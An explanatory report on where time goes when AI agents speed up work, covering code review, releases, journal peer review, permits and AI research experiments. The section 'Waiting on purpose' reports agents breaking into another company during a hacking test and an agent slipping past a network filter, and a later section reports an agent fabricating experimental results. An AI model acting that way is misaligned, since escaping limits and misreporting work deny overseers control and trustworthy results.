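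Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though they argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

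The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which left about twice as many changes per reviewer. If every change had still received the same review, anyone who already spent more than half of their available time on reviews could not have kept up. Larger changes also tend to take longer to read, so reviewers could probably handle fewer changes just as more were arriving.

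A merged pull request must still be released before people can use the software, and He and colleagues had no release records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

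| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Commits (saved bundles of edits) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

These figures come from the May 2026 working paper. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) gives a sample of more than 500,000 developers, apparently from a later version of the paper, and reports the same widening gap between code and releases.

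Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work at each stage. In their model, every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort spent checking and assembling it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one makes up for a lack of the other. At zero, the two must be combined in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. They estimate from the GitHub data that σ is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

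If the stage before produces *A* times as much while effort stays the same, the model says that a stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the stage before supplies 1% more. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is one half, for illustration, twice as much code gives 1.21 times as much output, and ten times as much gives 1.26 times. Even unlimited code gives only about 1.26 times as much output. If σ were 1, ten times as much code would give 3.2 times as much output. This ceiling resembles the one in Amdahl's law, but it limits how much a team produces rather than how soon it finishes.

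The estimate warrants caution. The model holds human effort at each stage fixed, although developers who save time on coding can spend some of it on reviewing. The 0.25 summarises how the gains shrink from stage to stage, so it is not separate evidence that people cause the shrinkage. A team that releases once a month may also put twice as much into each release without releasing more often.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose less on Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data don't show which.

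Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied what companies completed, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. A preliminary version of the study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, according to Jellyfish. The later version covers more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies up to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which teams completed the tasks and major features in their planning software did not change significantly, and those tasks did not become larger or more complex. This does not rule out a modest rise in the completion rate, and many of the companies were still working out how to use agents.

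### Does each change take longer?

Those figures all measure throughput. For elapsed time, TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports Chen and Stratton's finding that the average time to review and merge a pull request rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. If a change used to take two days to write, it was ready after about nine days. With the longer review, it takes about ten and a half days even if an agent writes it instantly.

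With 23% more changes, each staying open 49% longer, Little's law implies about 83% more open changes at any moment. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and comments per change rose by 35%. Companies responded by increasing the share of employees who review changes by 14%.

However, the longer wait doesn't explain why companies completed no more features. In a stable queue, changes leave as fast as they arrive, even if each one waits longer. If reviewers had kept their old pace while 23% more changes came in, the wait would have grown by 0.23 days every day and been 84 days longer after a year. It actually grew by about three and a half days, so reviewers must have merged or rejected most of the extra changes.

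The missing features therefore need another explanation. Many of the extra changes may have been corrections or small improvements that were never recorded in planning software. People who moved to reviewing also had less time to build things. Either could keep the number of features down without delaying the review of any single change.

He and colleagues split the elapsed time of each change into phases. They compared pull requests the company had labelled AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. The table covers the period after the company set its target.

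| Phase | AI-written changes compared with others |
|---|---|
| Coding: first commit to pull request | 3% shorter |
| Pickup: pull request to first human review | 15% longer |
| Review: first human review to merge or closure | 20% longer |
| Whole cycle | 22% longer |

These are averages of proportional differences, which is why the figure for the whole cycle can be higher than that for any phase.

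He and colleagues interpret the longer times as the bottleneck expected when writing code speeds up and reviewing it does not. But the comparison can't show how much the review queue grew, because a longer queue delays everyone's changes alike. It mostly shows that reviewers, once they start, take longer to finish reviewing AI-written changes. Those changes drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The measured cycle also starts at the first commit, when an agent may already have done most of the writing. The total time from request to finished feature could therefore be shorter, even though the measured cycle was 22% longer.

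The company-wide figures are better evidence of a queue. The 90th-percentile time to finish a merged change climbed to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell again in early 2026. For changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times recovered because the share of merged changes that received such a comment fell from a peak of 48% to 21%.

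Jellyfish's own analyses disagree with the study by Chen and Stratton. Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports rising numbers of pull requests and falling cycle times at more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. An earlier Jellyfish analysis found cycle times down by 24%, according to ZenML's *Large-Scale Analysis of AI Coding Tool Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2025). Both results could be correct if quick approvals became more common while careful reviews slowed down, because typical changes could then speed up even as the average time rose. Chen and Stratton's 49% is also the change after companies introduced agents, while Jellyfish's figures include tools that only assist a developer. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in AI adoption, but its figures are a good reason not to assume that reviews take longer everywhere.

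Faros AI, another vendor of engineering analytics, found in its 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but their review time was 91% longer. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), which cites these data, also puts writing and testing code at only 25% to 35% of the whole development process. If that is their share of elapsed time too, even instant coding would make delivery at most about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, assuming the queue doesn't change.

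### Can automated review remove the queue?

An AI reviewer can respond within seconds and check many changes at once, so the review queue might disappear once companies trust such tools. The waiting formula partly supports this. A human reviewer who receives 9.5 changes a day and can handle 10 has an average turnaround of two days. If software approves 1.5 of the 9.5 (about a sixth) by itself, the average turnaround for the rest falls by three-quarters, to half a day.

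The saving is smaller if the software approves only easy changes, as a cautious company would want. Suppose the 1.5 changes it approves each day would each have taken a third of the usual review time. The remaining eight are then harder on average, so the reviewer can handle only 8.9 such changes a day. Turnaround is about 1.1 days, which is still much shorter than two.

Automated code review removes the wait for a human reviewer only if the software decides whether to approve the change. If it only adds comments and a person must still approve, the wait remains. The comments might shorten the human review by catching obvious mistakes, but somebody may also have to read them and decide which are right.

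At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The capacity for careful human review seems to have been nearly fixed, and the company grew by relying on it less.

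He and colleagues detected no drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Automated review shortened the overall wait at this company, but nobody knows yet what the missing human reviews would have caught.

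Few companies have gone as far. By March 2026, 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample used some form of AI review, but AI agents wrote only about 23% of review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests, according to Infobae. The 49% increase therefore comes from companies that automated writing code much more than reviewing it, and is weak evidence about what would happen if they automated both.

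One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described suddenly realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. The study, which also surveyed developers, found no support for the idea that those who used AI for reviewing had less trouble with the number of changes. The interviews suggest this may be partly because overloaded teams are the most likely to adopt AI review. A correlation of this kind can't show whether those teams would have been worse off without it.

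Another remedy is to let fewer changes in. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes a project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from anyone who isn't already a trusted contributor. By Little's law, a team that merges eight changes a day and never has more than four open will have an average turnaround of at most half a day. But the limit can just move the wait earlier, so that finished work sits on a developer's machine or new work isn't started. It saves time if it leads people to drop changes that weren't worth reviewing. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* applies the same reasoning when it proposes binding agents to detailed specifications, so that they produce less code with fewer faults.

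### Is the release date the real wait?

A senior engineer quoted in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* said that there is only ever one bottleneck, and faster coding moves it somewhere else. If so, most of the time may go to something other than review, such as waiting for a release. Many teams release on a schedule, so a change that passes review on Tuesday may not reach users until the end of the month.

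GitLab, which sells tools for the whole development process, surveyed 1,528 software professionals. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, 85% of them agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. According to GitLab's report, work also waits at compliance, security scanning and deployment, which can all come after a reviewer has approved a change.

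For teams that release infrequently, waiting for the next release may well delay changes more than review and merging do. If a team releases every 14 days and changes become ready at random times, each change waits seven days on average. With monthly releases, the average wait is about 15 days, which is longer than the 10.48 days that Chen and Stratton found for review and merging. A team that switched from fortnightly to daily releases would cut the average wait by six and a half days, nearly twice what the longer reviews added.

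Faster review still helps teams that release on a fixed schedule. If a team with fortnightly releases shortens its reviews by 1.5 days, most changes will still go out on the same date, but about one in nine will catch an earlier release and reach users 14 days sooner, so the average saving is still 1.5 days. The saving disappears only if people plan their work around the release date and use the extra time to finish later.

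Fixed release schedules also can't explain most of what the studies found. Chen and Stratton measured time only until a team merged a change, as did He and colleagues, so their figures exclude any later wait for a release. A team might hold back merges shortly before a release, but it presumably did that before it had agents. A fixed schedule could explain part of the gap that Demirer and colleagues found between code and releases, but not the flat number of completed features, because a monthly schedule delays features without reducing how many a team finishes in a year.

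More code also makes infrequent releases riskier. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a fault serious enough to stop the release. A release with 20 changes then has an 18% chance of being stopped. If agents triple the number of changes and the schedule stays the same, the chance rises to 45%, and a fault holds up 59 other changes instead of 19. Releasing three times as often would bring each release back to 20 changes and shorten the wait, if the checks before a release don't take people too long to repeat.

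## Can approvals and other people's decisions be made faster?

Like code reviewers, journal editors, ethics boards, auditors and permit offices make decisions that hold up other people's work. They may spend only hours judging a file while its sender waits months for an answer.

Scientific publishing has some of the best figures on the gap between how long a decision takes and how much work it requires. Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor usually asks two or more experts to review it. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) notes that peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although reviewers spend only about six hours per review in each round. The two figures come from different studies, and the six-hour figure is much less certain.

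*Duration and quality of the peer review process* (Huisman and Smits, 2017) bases the 17-week figure on 3,500 review experiences that authors reported to the website SciRev between 2013 and 2016. The figure is the average for accepted papers, which went through an average of 2.03 rounds of review, and it counts only the time the journal had the paper. Authors took another 39 days on average over their first revision. The sample is not representative, because authors chose whether to report. Fields also differ a lot, with an average of 12 weeks in medicine and 25 in economics and business.

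The six hours is a cautious assumption rather than a measured time. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) used it in *A billion-dollar donation* to estimate the value of reviewers' mostly unpaid work. Reviewers had reported averages of 8.5 and 6 hours in two surveys and a median of 5 in a third. Austrian scientists surveyed for *The political economy of academic publishing* estimated 7.35 hours. Six hours per round may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how long they work and a second-round review probably takes less time than a first.

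Even if each review takes six hours, reviewing is a tiny part of the wait. Reviewers of the same paper work at the same time, so two rounds add about 12 hours to the critical path, which is less than 2% of the 680 hours in seventeen 40-hour working weeks. If agents made the reviewers ten times faster, the journal's decision would come about 11 working hours sooner and still take nearly four months.

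### Where the weeks go

Finding reviewers takes some of the time. *Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals* cites an analysis of 19 journals in which over 113,000 of more than 180,000 invitations to review were unsuccessful. At that rate, an editor needs about 2.7 invitations for each reviewer. If the editor has two places to fill, invites one person at a time for each and gives everyone a week to answer, filling both takes 3.7 weeks on average.

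An editor who invites five people at once has about a 61% chance of getting at least two reviewers in the first week, though sometimes four or five will accept and write more reviews than the journal needs. An agent could do better by looking for suitable people who have not reviewed recently and sending the next invitation as soon as someone declines, though the people it invites may still be too busy to accept.

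Other delays happen before any reviewer sees the paper. Editors reject some papers without review, often because the subject doesn't suit the journal. Huisman and Smits remark that reading the abstract is often enough to tell. Yet rejections without review took 12 days on average, and 17% took more than four weeks. An agent could flag unsuitable papers on the day they arrive, so the editor would only have to confirm.

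Most of the remaining delay comes from reviewers putting the work off, which is easy to do because reviewing is usually anonymous and unpaid. Huisman and Smits cite a study by Thompson and colleagues in which a journal's median time to first response fell from 90 days to 70 when it paid reviewers. The share of responses that took more than six months fell from 16% to 1%, and the reviews got longer. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but 20 days is far more than anyone could save by reading faster. Paying reviewers, or having an editor chase late ones, can apparently shorten the wait more than a very capable reading assistant can.

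Authors have more to gain from agents than reviewers do. With one revision of average length, a paper takes about 158 days from submission to acceptance, 119 with the journal and 39 with its authors. If an agent cut the revision to four days, the total would fall to 123. Four days is optimistic, because some revisions need new experiments and all need the co-authors' agreement. One researcher whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted said the response of co-authors "cannot be changed".

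A rejection causes an even longer delay. For rejected papers, the journal's first response took 16 weeks on average, and the authors then had to start again elsewhere. An agent that avoided one such rejection, by choosing a more suitable journal or spotting a fatal error before submission, would save the authors more than three times as much time as the fast revision.

### The parts of an approval

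Most approvals have the same parts as peer review, and some also have a waiting period set by law. Suppose a company applies for a permit and the office finds the file incomplete. The company takes 10 days to supply what is missing, the file spends another 15 days in the queue, and an official needs 3 days to reread it. The table compares this with an application in which agents do the writing and reading ten times faster and the file is complete the first time.

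| Part of the approval | Days without agents | Days with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the file | 20 | 2 |
| Queueing | 15 | 15 |
| Reading | 5 | 0.5 |
| Asking for more | 28 | 0 |
| Deciding | 7 | 7 |
| Period for public objections | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 105 | 54.5 |

The permit arrives nearly twice as fast, and more than half of the saving comes from avoiding the request for more information. If the agents were fast but still left something out, the process would take 70.8 days. An applicant should therefore use an agent both to write the file and to check it against the office's requirements. The agent can't confirm facts such as where a property boundary lies, so somebody has to check them before signing.

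The 15 days in the queue don't depend on how quickly this applicant works, but an agent might find a shorter queue. GitLab's handbook page *Non-Linear Productivity* sets the goal of having agents act on idle code changes, for example by finding another approver. This would help when the first approver is away and a colleague has time, but not when every approver is overloaded. Agents may also increase the number of applications by making them easier to write, as they did with code changes.

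An agent can summarise a file for an official, compare it with earlier cases and point out where it breaks a rule. The decision is harder to hand over, because somebody must answer for it and software can't. An official who wrongly approves a dangerous building can lose their job or have to explain themselves in court, so they have a reason to be careful and the victims have someone to hold responsible. An office could still shorten the seven days by letting officials decide as soon as a file is ready instead of waiting for a weekly meeting.

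The period for objections gives neighbours time to notice the plan, understand it and talk to each other. An agent could explain a 600-page application to them in an afternoon, which might be an argument for a shorter period, but people would still need time to find out about the application. Some laws would allow the office to read the file during the objection period. In the example with agents, this would cut the total from 54.5 days to 39.

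Ethics approvals for medical research take 50 to 138 days on average, according to figures that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite. They asked biomedical researchers whether future AI could make various tasks a hundred times faster. Four of the seven who answered found this plausible for ethics approval, and three of eight found it plausible for publishing. A hundredfold speedup would cut ethics approval to between half a day and a day and a half. That is hard to reconcile with the study's most advanced scenario, in which AI prepares the documents but humans still verify them and sign off, because a board that meets once a month can't sign off within a day.

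Such waits have a large effect on the study's forecast. Its example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work, which AI makes a hundred times faster, and 12 months of laboratory work, which shrinks to 3.4 months. The project then takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. If seven of the 24 months were spent waiting for an ethics board and a journal, and those waits stayed the same length, the project would take 10.5 months, a 3.4-fold speedup.

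### Approvals inside organisations

People may blame the wrong part of a process for delays. An article on GovEvents describes an unnamed government client who was certain that the engineering and security teams were holding up new software. When the client's staff traced the process from request to working software, manual approval and release took only two days. The long delays came from passing requirements between groups, waiting in queues and releasing too much at once. This is one consultant's anecdote, and it doesn't give the total time, but it shows why a team should record where a file sits each day before buying an agent to speed up approval.

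LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes a team that used to wait for a software design review before starting approval. The team now starts approval as soon as a request arrives. Its target was to cut total time by at least half. Starting approval early is a bet of the kind discussed earlier, because the approver may have to look again if the review changes the design.

GitLab's *Redesigning the work* goes further and recommends that, before adding agents, teams remove steps that exist only to coordinate people or to cope with slow manual work. For instance, a weekly meeting to divide up work may have no purpose once an agent can do the work in an hour. GitLab adds that new steps may become necessary, such as verifying the agent's output.

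### Permits, mergers and medicines

Faster work can shorten a legal waiting period that gives officials time to investigate, but not one that gives the public time to prepare. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and usually wait 30 days before completing it. Officials can end the wait early if they find no problem. If they ask for more documents, a further waiting period, usually of 30 days, begins only after the companies supply them. An agent that finds the documents in a week instead of three months brings the merger forward by almost three months. New federal regulations, by contrast, generally can't take effect until 30 days after publication, however quickly officials work, because that time is for the people who have to comply.

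Environmental permits can take far longer. Before a US agency approves a project with major environmental effects, such as a highway, it must write an environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, found that the process took 4.5 years on average for decisions made from 2010 to 2018, with a median of 3.5. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit, which agencies can extend. The limit may move work to before the official start, which would reduce the recorded time more than the applicant's wait. Agents could plausibly speed up the drafting and sort thousands of public comments by subject, but they can't survey breeding birds outside the breeding season or settle a dispute between two agencies.

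The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has tried to shorten its reviews by reorganising them. After a 60-day check of the application, it normally aims to decide on an entirely new drug within ten months, or six for a priority drug. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, which it aims to review in one to two months. Companies with a voucher must send in their manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application and answer questions promptly. Specialists from different offices read the file and then meet for a day to discuss it.

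Counted from the day the first documents arrive, the review would take at least three to four months rather than one to two, which is still much faster than the usual eight to twelve. These changes get the file in earlier, cut the time spent waiting for answers and bring the people who must agree into one room, none of which requires AI. If an agency makes such changes while also giving its reviewers AI tools, a fall in approval times won't show that the tools caused it. The vouchers may also slow down other drugs if the same reviewers handle both. Faster review also doesn't shorten the clinical trials, which take years and are over before most of this review begins.

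### Speeding up a check, delegating it or dropping it

If a check is too slow, an organisation can help the person who does it, let software decide, or stop checking. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applications contain a serious fault. A person takes 10 days to return each application and catches 40 of the 50 faults. With an agent's help, the person takes 4 days and still catches 40 if they stay as careful. Software decides immediately but catches only 30.

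| How the organisation checks | Wait per application | Faulty applications approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 days | 10 |
| A person with an agent's help | 4 days | 10 |
| Software alone | None | 20 |
| No check | None | 50 |

Making a human check faster strengthens the case for keeping it, because replacing it with software then saves less time. If each day of waiting costs $1,000, replacing the unaided person with software saves $10,000 per application but lets through one more fault per hundred applications, so it is worth doing if a fault costs less than $1 million on average. Replacing the person who has an agent's help saves only $4,000 per application, so it is worth doing only if a fault costs less than $400,000 on average.

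If a check rarely catches a serious problem, it may be better to drop it than to automate it. Even if the software is free, it raises false alarms, and each one sends a sound application back to the applicant.

The share of faulty applications may not stay at 5%, because people take more care when they expect someone to check their work. Checking a random tenth of applications would preserve some of that care, and the rest could go through without the wait. Software that misses one kind of fault may miss it in every application, and applicants can learn to exploit this. A model may be especially poor at finding faults in an application that a copy of it wrote.

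Academic publishing has checks that people could drop or share. One is the round of revisions, which is fairly recent. Huisman and Smits quote the economist Glenn Ellison as saying that journals in the early 1950s accepted or rejected almost every submission outright. Returning to that practice would save weeks, but authors value the improvement from revising, which they rated at 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 5.

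When journals reject a paper, they could also pass their reviews on to the next journal. Aczel and colleagues estimate that this would save reviewers about 28 million hours a year if each paper needed one fewer review. The second journal would lose an independent opinion, and one unfair review could count against a paper at more than one journal.

Many researchers already avoid the wait by posting a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read before peer review. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an average of 199 days between the preprint and the published version, so other researchers can build on a result more than six months sooner. The risk is that a reviewer later finds a serious error. That risk is reasonable when the next step is a cheap experiment, but much less so when it is treating a patient.

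### Waiting on purpose

An organisation may also add a wait because it doesn't trust its existing checks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

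On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them that involved tools. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

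That pause has no fixed length, so faster work on the safeguards could shorten it. Agents could write monitoring software or search for holes in the network filter. But OpenAI paused because it could not rely on its agents to stay within their limits. If it let the same agents decide when the safeguards were good enough, it would lose much of the assurance it was waiting for.

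## How much of AI research is waiting for experiments?

AI research involves a lot of waiting because researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether an idea will improve a model. They have to train or run one to find out, which can take anywhere from minutes to months, and the result often decides what they try next. They can often reduce the wait by finding a shorter experiment that answers the same question.

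### One research cycle

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, which can lead to new ideas. Designing an experiment includes writing its code, which then often has to wait for chips because researchers share them.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of ordering the training data improves a language model.

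| Step | Kind of time | Days | Days with an agent ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the idea and plan the test | Labour | 1 | 0.1 |
| Write and debug the code | Labour | 2 | 0.2 |
| Queue for chips | Waiting | 1 | 1 |
| Run the experiment | Waiting | 2 | 2 |
| Analyse the results | Labour | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 7 | 3.4 |

The agent roughly doubles the team's speed, from 52 rounds a year to 107. An infinitely fast agent would complete 122 rounds a year, because the queue and the run would still take three days in each round.

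Agents can already attempt all the labour in the table. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a system that thinks of ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and writes a paper. They submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. The system still works in stages. It gets a first version running, tunes its settings, carries out the main research, and then runs ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. Each stage starts from the best version the previous stage produced, so it can't begin until that stage is over.

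### Scarce chips and long runs

More chips would eliminate the day spent waiting in the queue, but the run would still take two days on the same number of chips. Faster chips would shorten the run. Spreading it over more chips would too, but only up to a point.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a planning guide that includes an example with nine half-hour experiments. Five test existing methods for comparison, one tests the new method, and three are ablations. Running them all takes four and a half hours on one chip, or one hour in two batches on eight chips. With a thousand chips it would still take an hour, because the guide tells agents to leave the ablations until the new method works. So three and a half of the original hours are due to a shortage of chips, and the remaining hour is due to the length of a run and the order of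 the steps.

A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory can finish, while the length of a run limits how many rounds one line of research can complete. With unlimited chips, the team in the first table could test a thousand ideas at once, but each round would still take 2.4 days with the faster agent, so one line of research could complete about 152 rounds a year.

Agents can make the chip shortage worse. If they write experiments ten times as fast and the number of chips stays the same, the queue grows until somebody starts rejecting experiments, much as the queue for code review does. Agents also run on chips, which may leave fewer for experiments.

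### How long agents spend on experiments

Zhang and colleagues timed three agents as they carried out research projects from idea to finished paper. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code, using models from early 2026. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117. The main experiments ran on a computer with a single A6000 graphics chip.

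| Agent | Average time per paper | Experiments planned per paper | Papers that did not match the agent's own code or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13.0 hours | 10.6 | 31% |
| Codex | 6.8 hours | 5.7 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.1 hours | 13.2 | 77% |

The experiment stage took 67% to 83% of the elapsed time. The agents spent only 3% to 8% of the time checking and revising their own work.

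A short time per paper did not always mean that an agent was efficient. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but finished soonest, partly because it made up results instead of running the experiments. Claude Code took more than 40 hours on some papers, mainly because it kept revising and rerunning its experiments. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference, so research of that quality might have taken longer.

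More powerful hardware did not improve the papers. Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight topics that required a graphics chip, this time on eight H100s, which are much faster than the A6000. The budget matched that of the original runs, and the average review score fell from about 4.5 to 4.3 out of 10. They conclude that the agent's limited ability to design experiments, rather than a lack of computing power, was holding the papers back.

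That seems a fair conclusion about Codex, which planned few experiments and often described its papers as pilot studies. An agent that can't think of more experiments worth running has little use for more chips. But the test compared the papers' quality, not how long they took to produce, so it doesn't show whether faster chips shortened the work. It also doesn't show that researchers with more good ideas than they can test have enough chips. In Yamada and colleagues' system, an automated reviewer rated the papers higher when the agents ran more experiments.

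### What the shares imply

If the whole experiment stage were waiting time, Amdahl's law would allow only a small speedup from faster agents. With experiments at 67% of elapsed time, agents that did everything else ten times faster would give an overall speedup of 1.42, and the limit would be 1.49 even if everything else took no time. With experiments at 83%, the speedup would be 1.18 and the limit 1.20.

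These limits are very rough, because the experiment stage also includes writing and debugging the code. Zhang and colleagues don't separate that work from the time the experiments spent running. If it took up half of the stage, the limits would rise from 1.49 and 1.20 to about 3.0 and 2.4.

The shares also come from work that agents had already made faster. Suppose an agent finishes a project in ten hours, six of labour and four of waiting for runs. A person who works a tenth as fast would need 60 hours of labour and the same four hours of waiting. Waiting is then 40% of the agent's project but only 6% of the person's. Replacing the person with the agent makes the project 6.4 times as fast, but speeding up the agent's labour could then make it at most 2.5 times faster again. The timings are therefore evidence of how much further agents can speed up, but not of how much faster they already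 are than people.

Researchers at a large AI company may divide their time quite differently. Their experiments can be far too big for one A6000, and teams compete for chips. To find out how much time they spend waiting, the company would need to record when each experiment joined the queue, started and finished.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research, but none records these times directly. The closest would use software to track how researchers divide their day between activities such as coding, monitoring experiments and checking AI output. However, if a researcher read papers while waiting for a run to finish, the software would count that time as reading. Another measure would track how a company divides its computing power between uses such as training, experiments and running its own agents. That would show whether agents were taking chips away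 from experiments, but not how long the experiments had to wait.

Other proposed measures include surveys of how much time staff think AI saves them, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Chan and colleagues warn that these measures could show a lot of automation without much faster progress if one remaining human task holds everything up. Long experiments could hold up progress in the same way.

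### What five researchers expected

Without such records, the main evidence about leading companies is the opinion of people who have worked there. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at these companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much mental labour. The copies would run on their own chips, and the computing power for experiments would grow only as fast as it had in recent years.

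Most of the five thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already backlogged waiting for chips, so more labour would not produce an enormous speedup. Another pointed to the physical-world data that robotics needs, which arrives slowly however many researchers are waiting for it.

The table gives their estimates, with the overall speedup worked out from each answer.

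| Interviewee | Speedup of a past project | AI progress with the digital copies | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' progress in 2, 30 years' in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' in 0.3, 10 years' in 3 or 4 | 10 at first, then about 3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' in 1, 10 years' in 1 or 2 | 3 at first, then 5 to 10 |

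Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. All of these figures are far below 900, as one would expect if much of the time is spent waiting. If the waits stayed the same length, workers 30 times as fast could double the pace of research only if labour on the critical path took up about half of the elapsed time. For a twentyfold speedup, it would have to take up 98% of that time.

The interviewees disagreed widely about how much agents could shorten the waits. When asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if nobody ever made a bug, one said 5% and two said between two and five times. When asked about running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible, one said 5% and another said tenfold. Some answers are hard to reconcile. The fifth interviewee expected each suggested improvement to help by at most 20%, but still thought ten years' progress could happen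 in one or two.

These estimates are opinions about a hypothetical situation. The interviews took place in March 2024, before today's research agents existed, so none of the interviewees had worked with them. Forethought found the five interviewees through its interviewers' professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their explanations of what slows research down are more useful than their estimates.

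### Cutting the wait

Researchers already have several ways to wait less, and agents could help with all of them. One is to test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. Training a model with a tenth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on a tenth as much text takes about a hundredth of the computation.

Suppose a team has 20 ideas and can run one experiment at a time. If a full test takes two days, testing all 20 takes 40 days. If a smaller version of the test takes a tenth of a day, the team can screen all 20 ideas in two days and fully test the best three in another six days. The total is eight days, which is five times as fast.

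According to Forethought's interviewees, researchers do this routinely, and the time needed to write the code is usually the limit on small experiments. This makes them the easiest experiments for agents to speed up. Suppose writing each small test takes a person a day and an agent a tenth of a day, and running 20 of them takes two days in total. The agent then cuts the time for all 20 from 22 days to four.

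Early stopping saves time by ending a training run when its results are clearly worse than the alternatives. If eight runs in ten are failures that a researcher can recognise a quarter of the way through, stopping them then cuts the average run to 40% of its full length. The same chips can then run two and a half times as many experiments. A successful run takes as long as before, but it may start sooner because the queue is shorter.

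An agent can watch every run day and night, whereas a person may not notice a failure until the next morning. Large runs are harder to judge, since the people who monitor them rely on rules of thumb and sometimes step in to fix problems. Chan and colleagues note that there is little evidence yet of how well AI systems do this. Stopping a run too early can also mean abandoning a method that starts slowly but ends up ahead.

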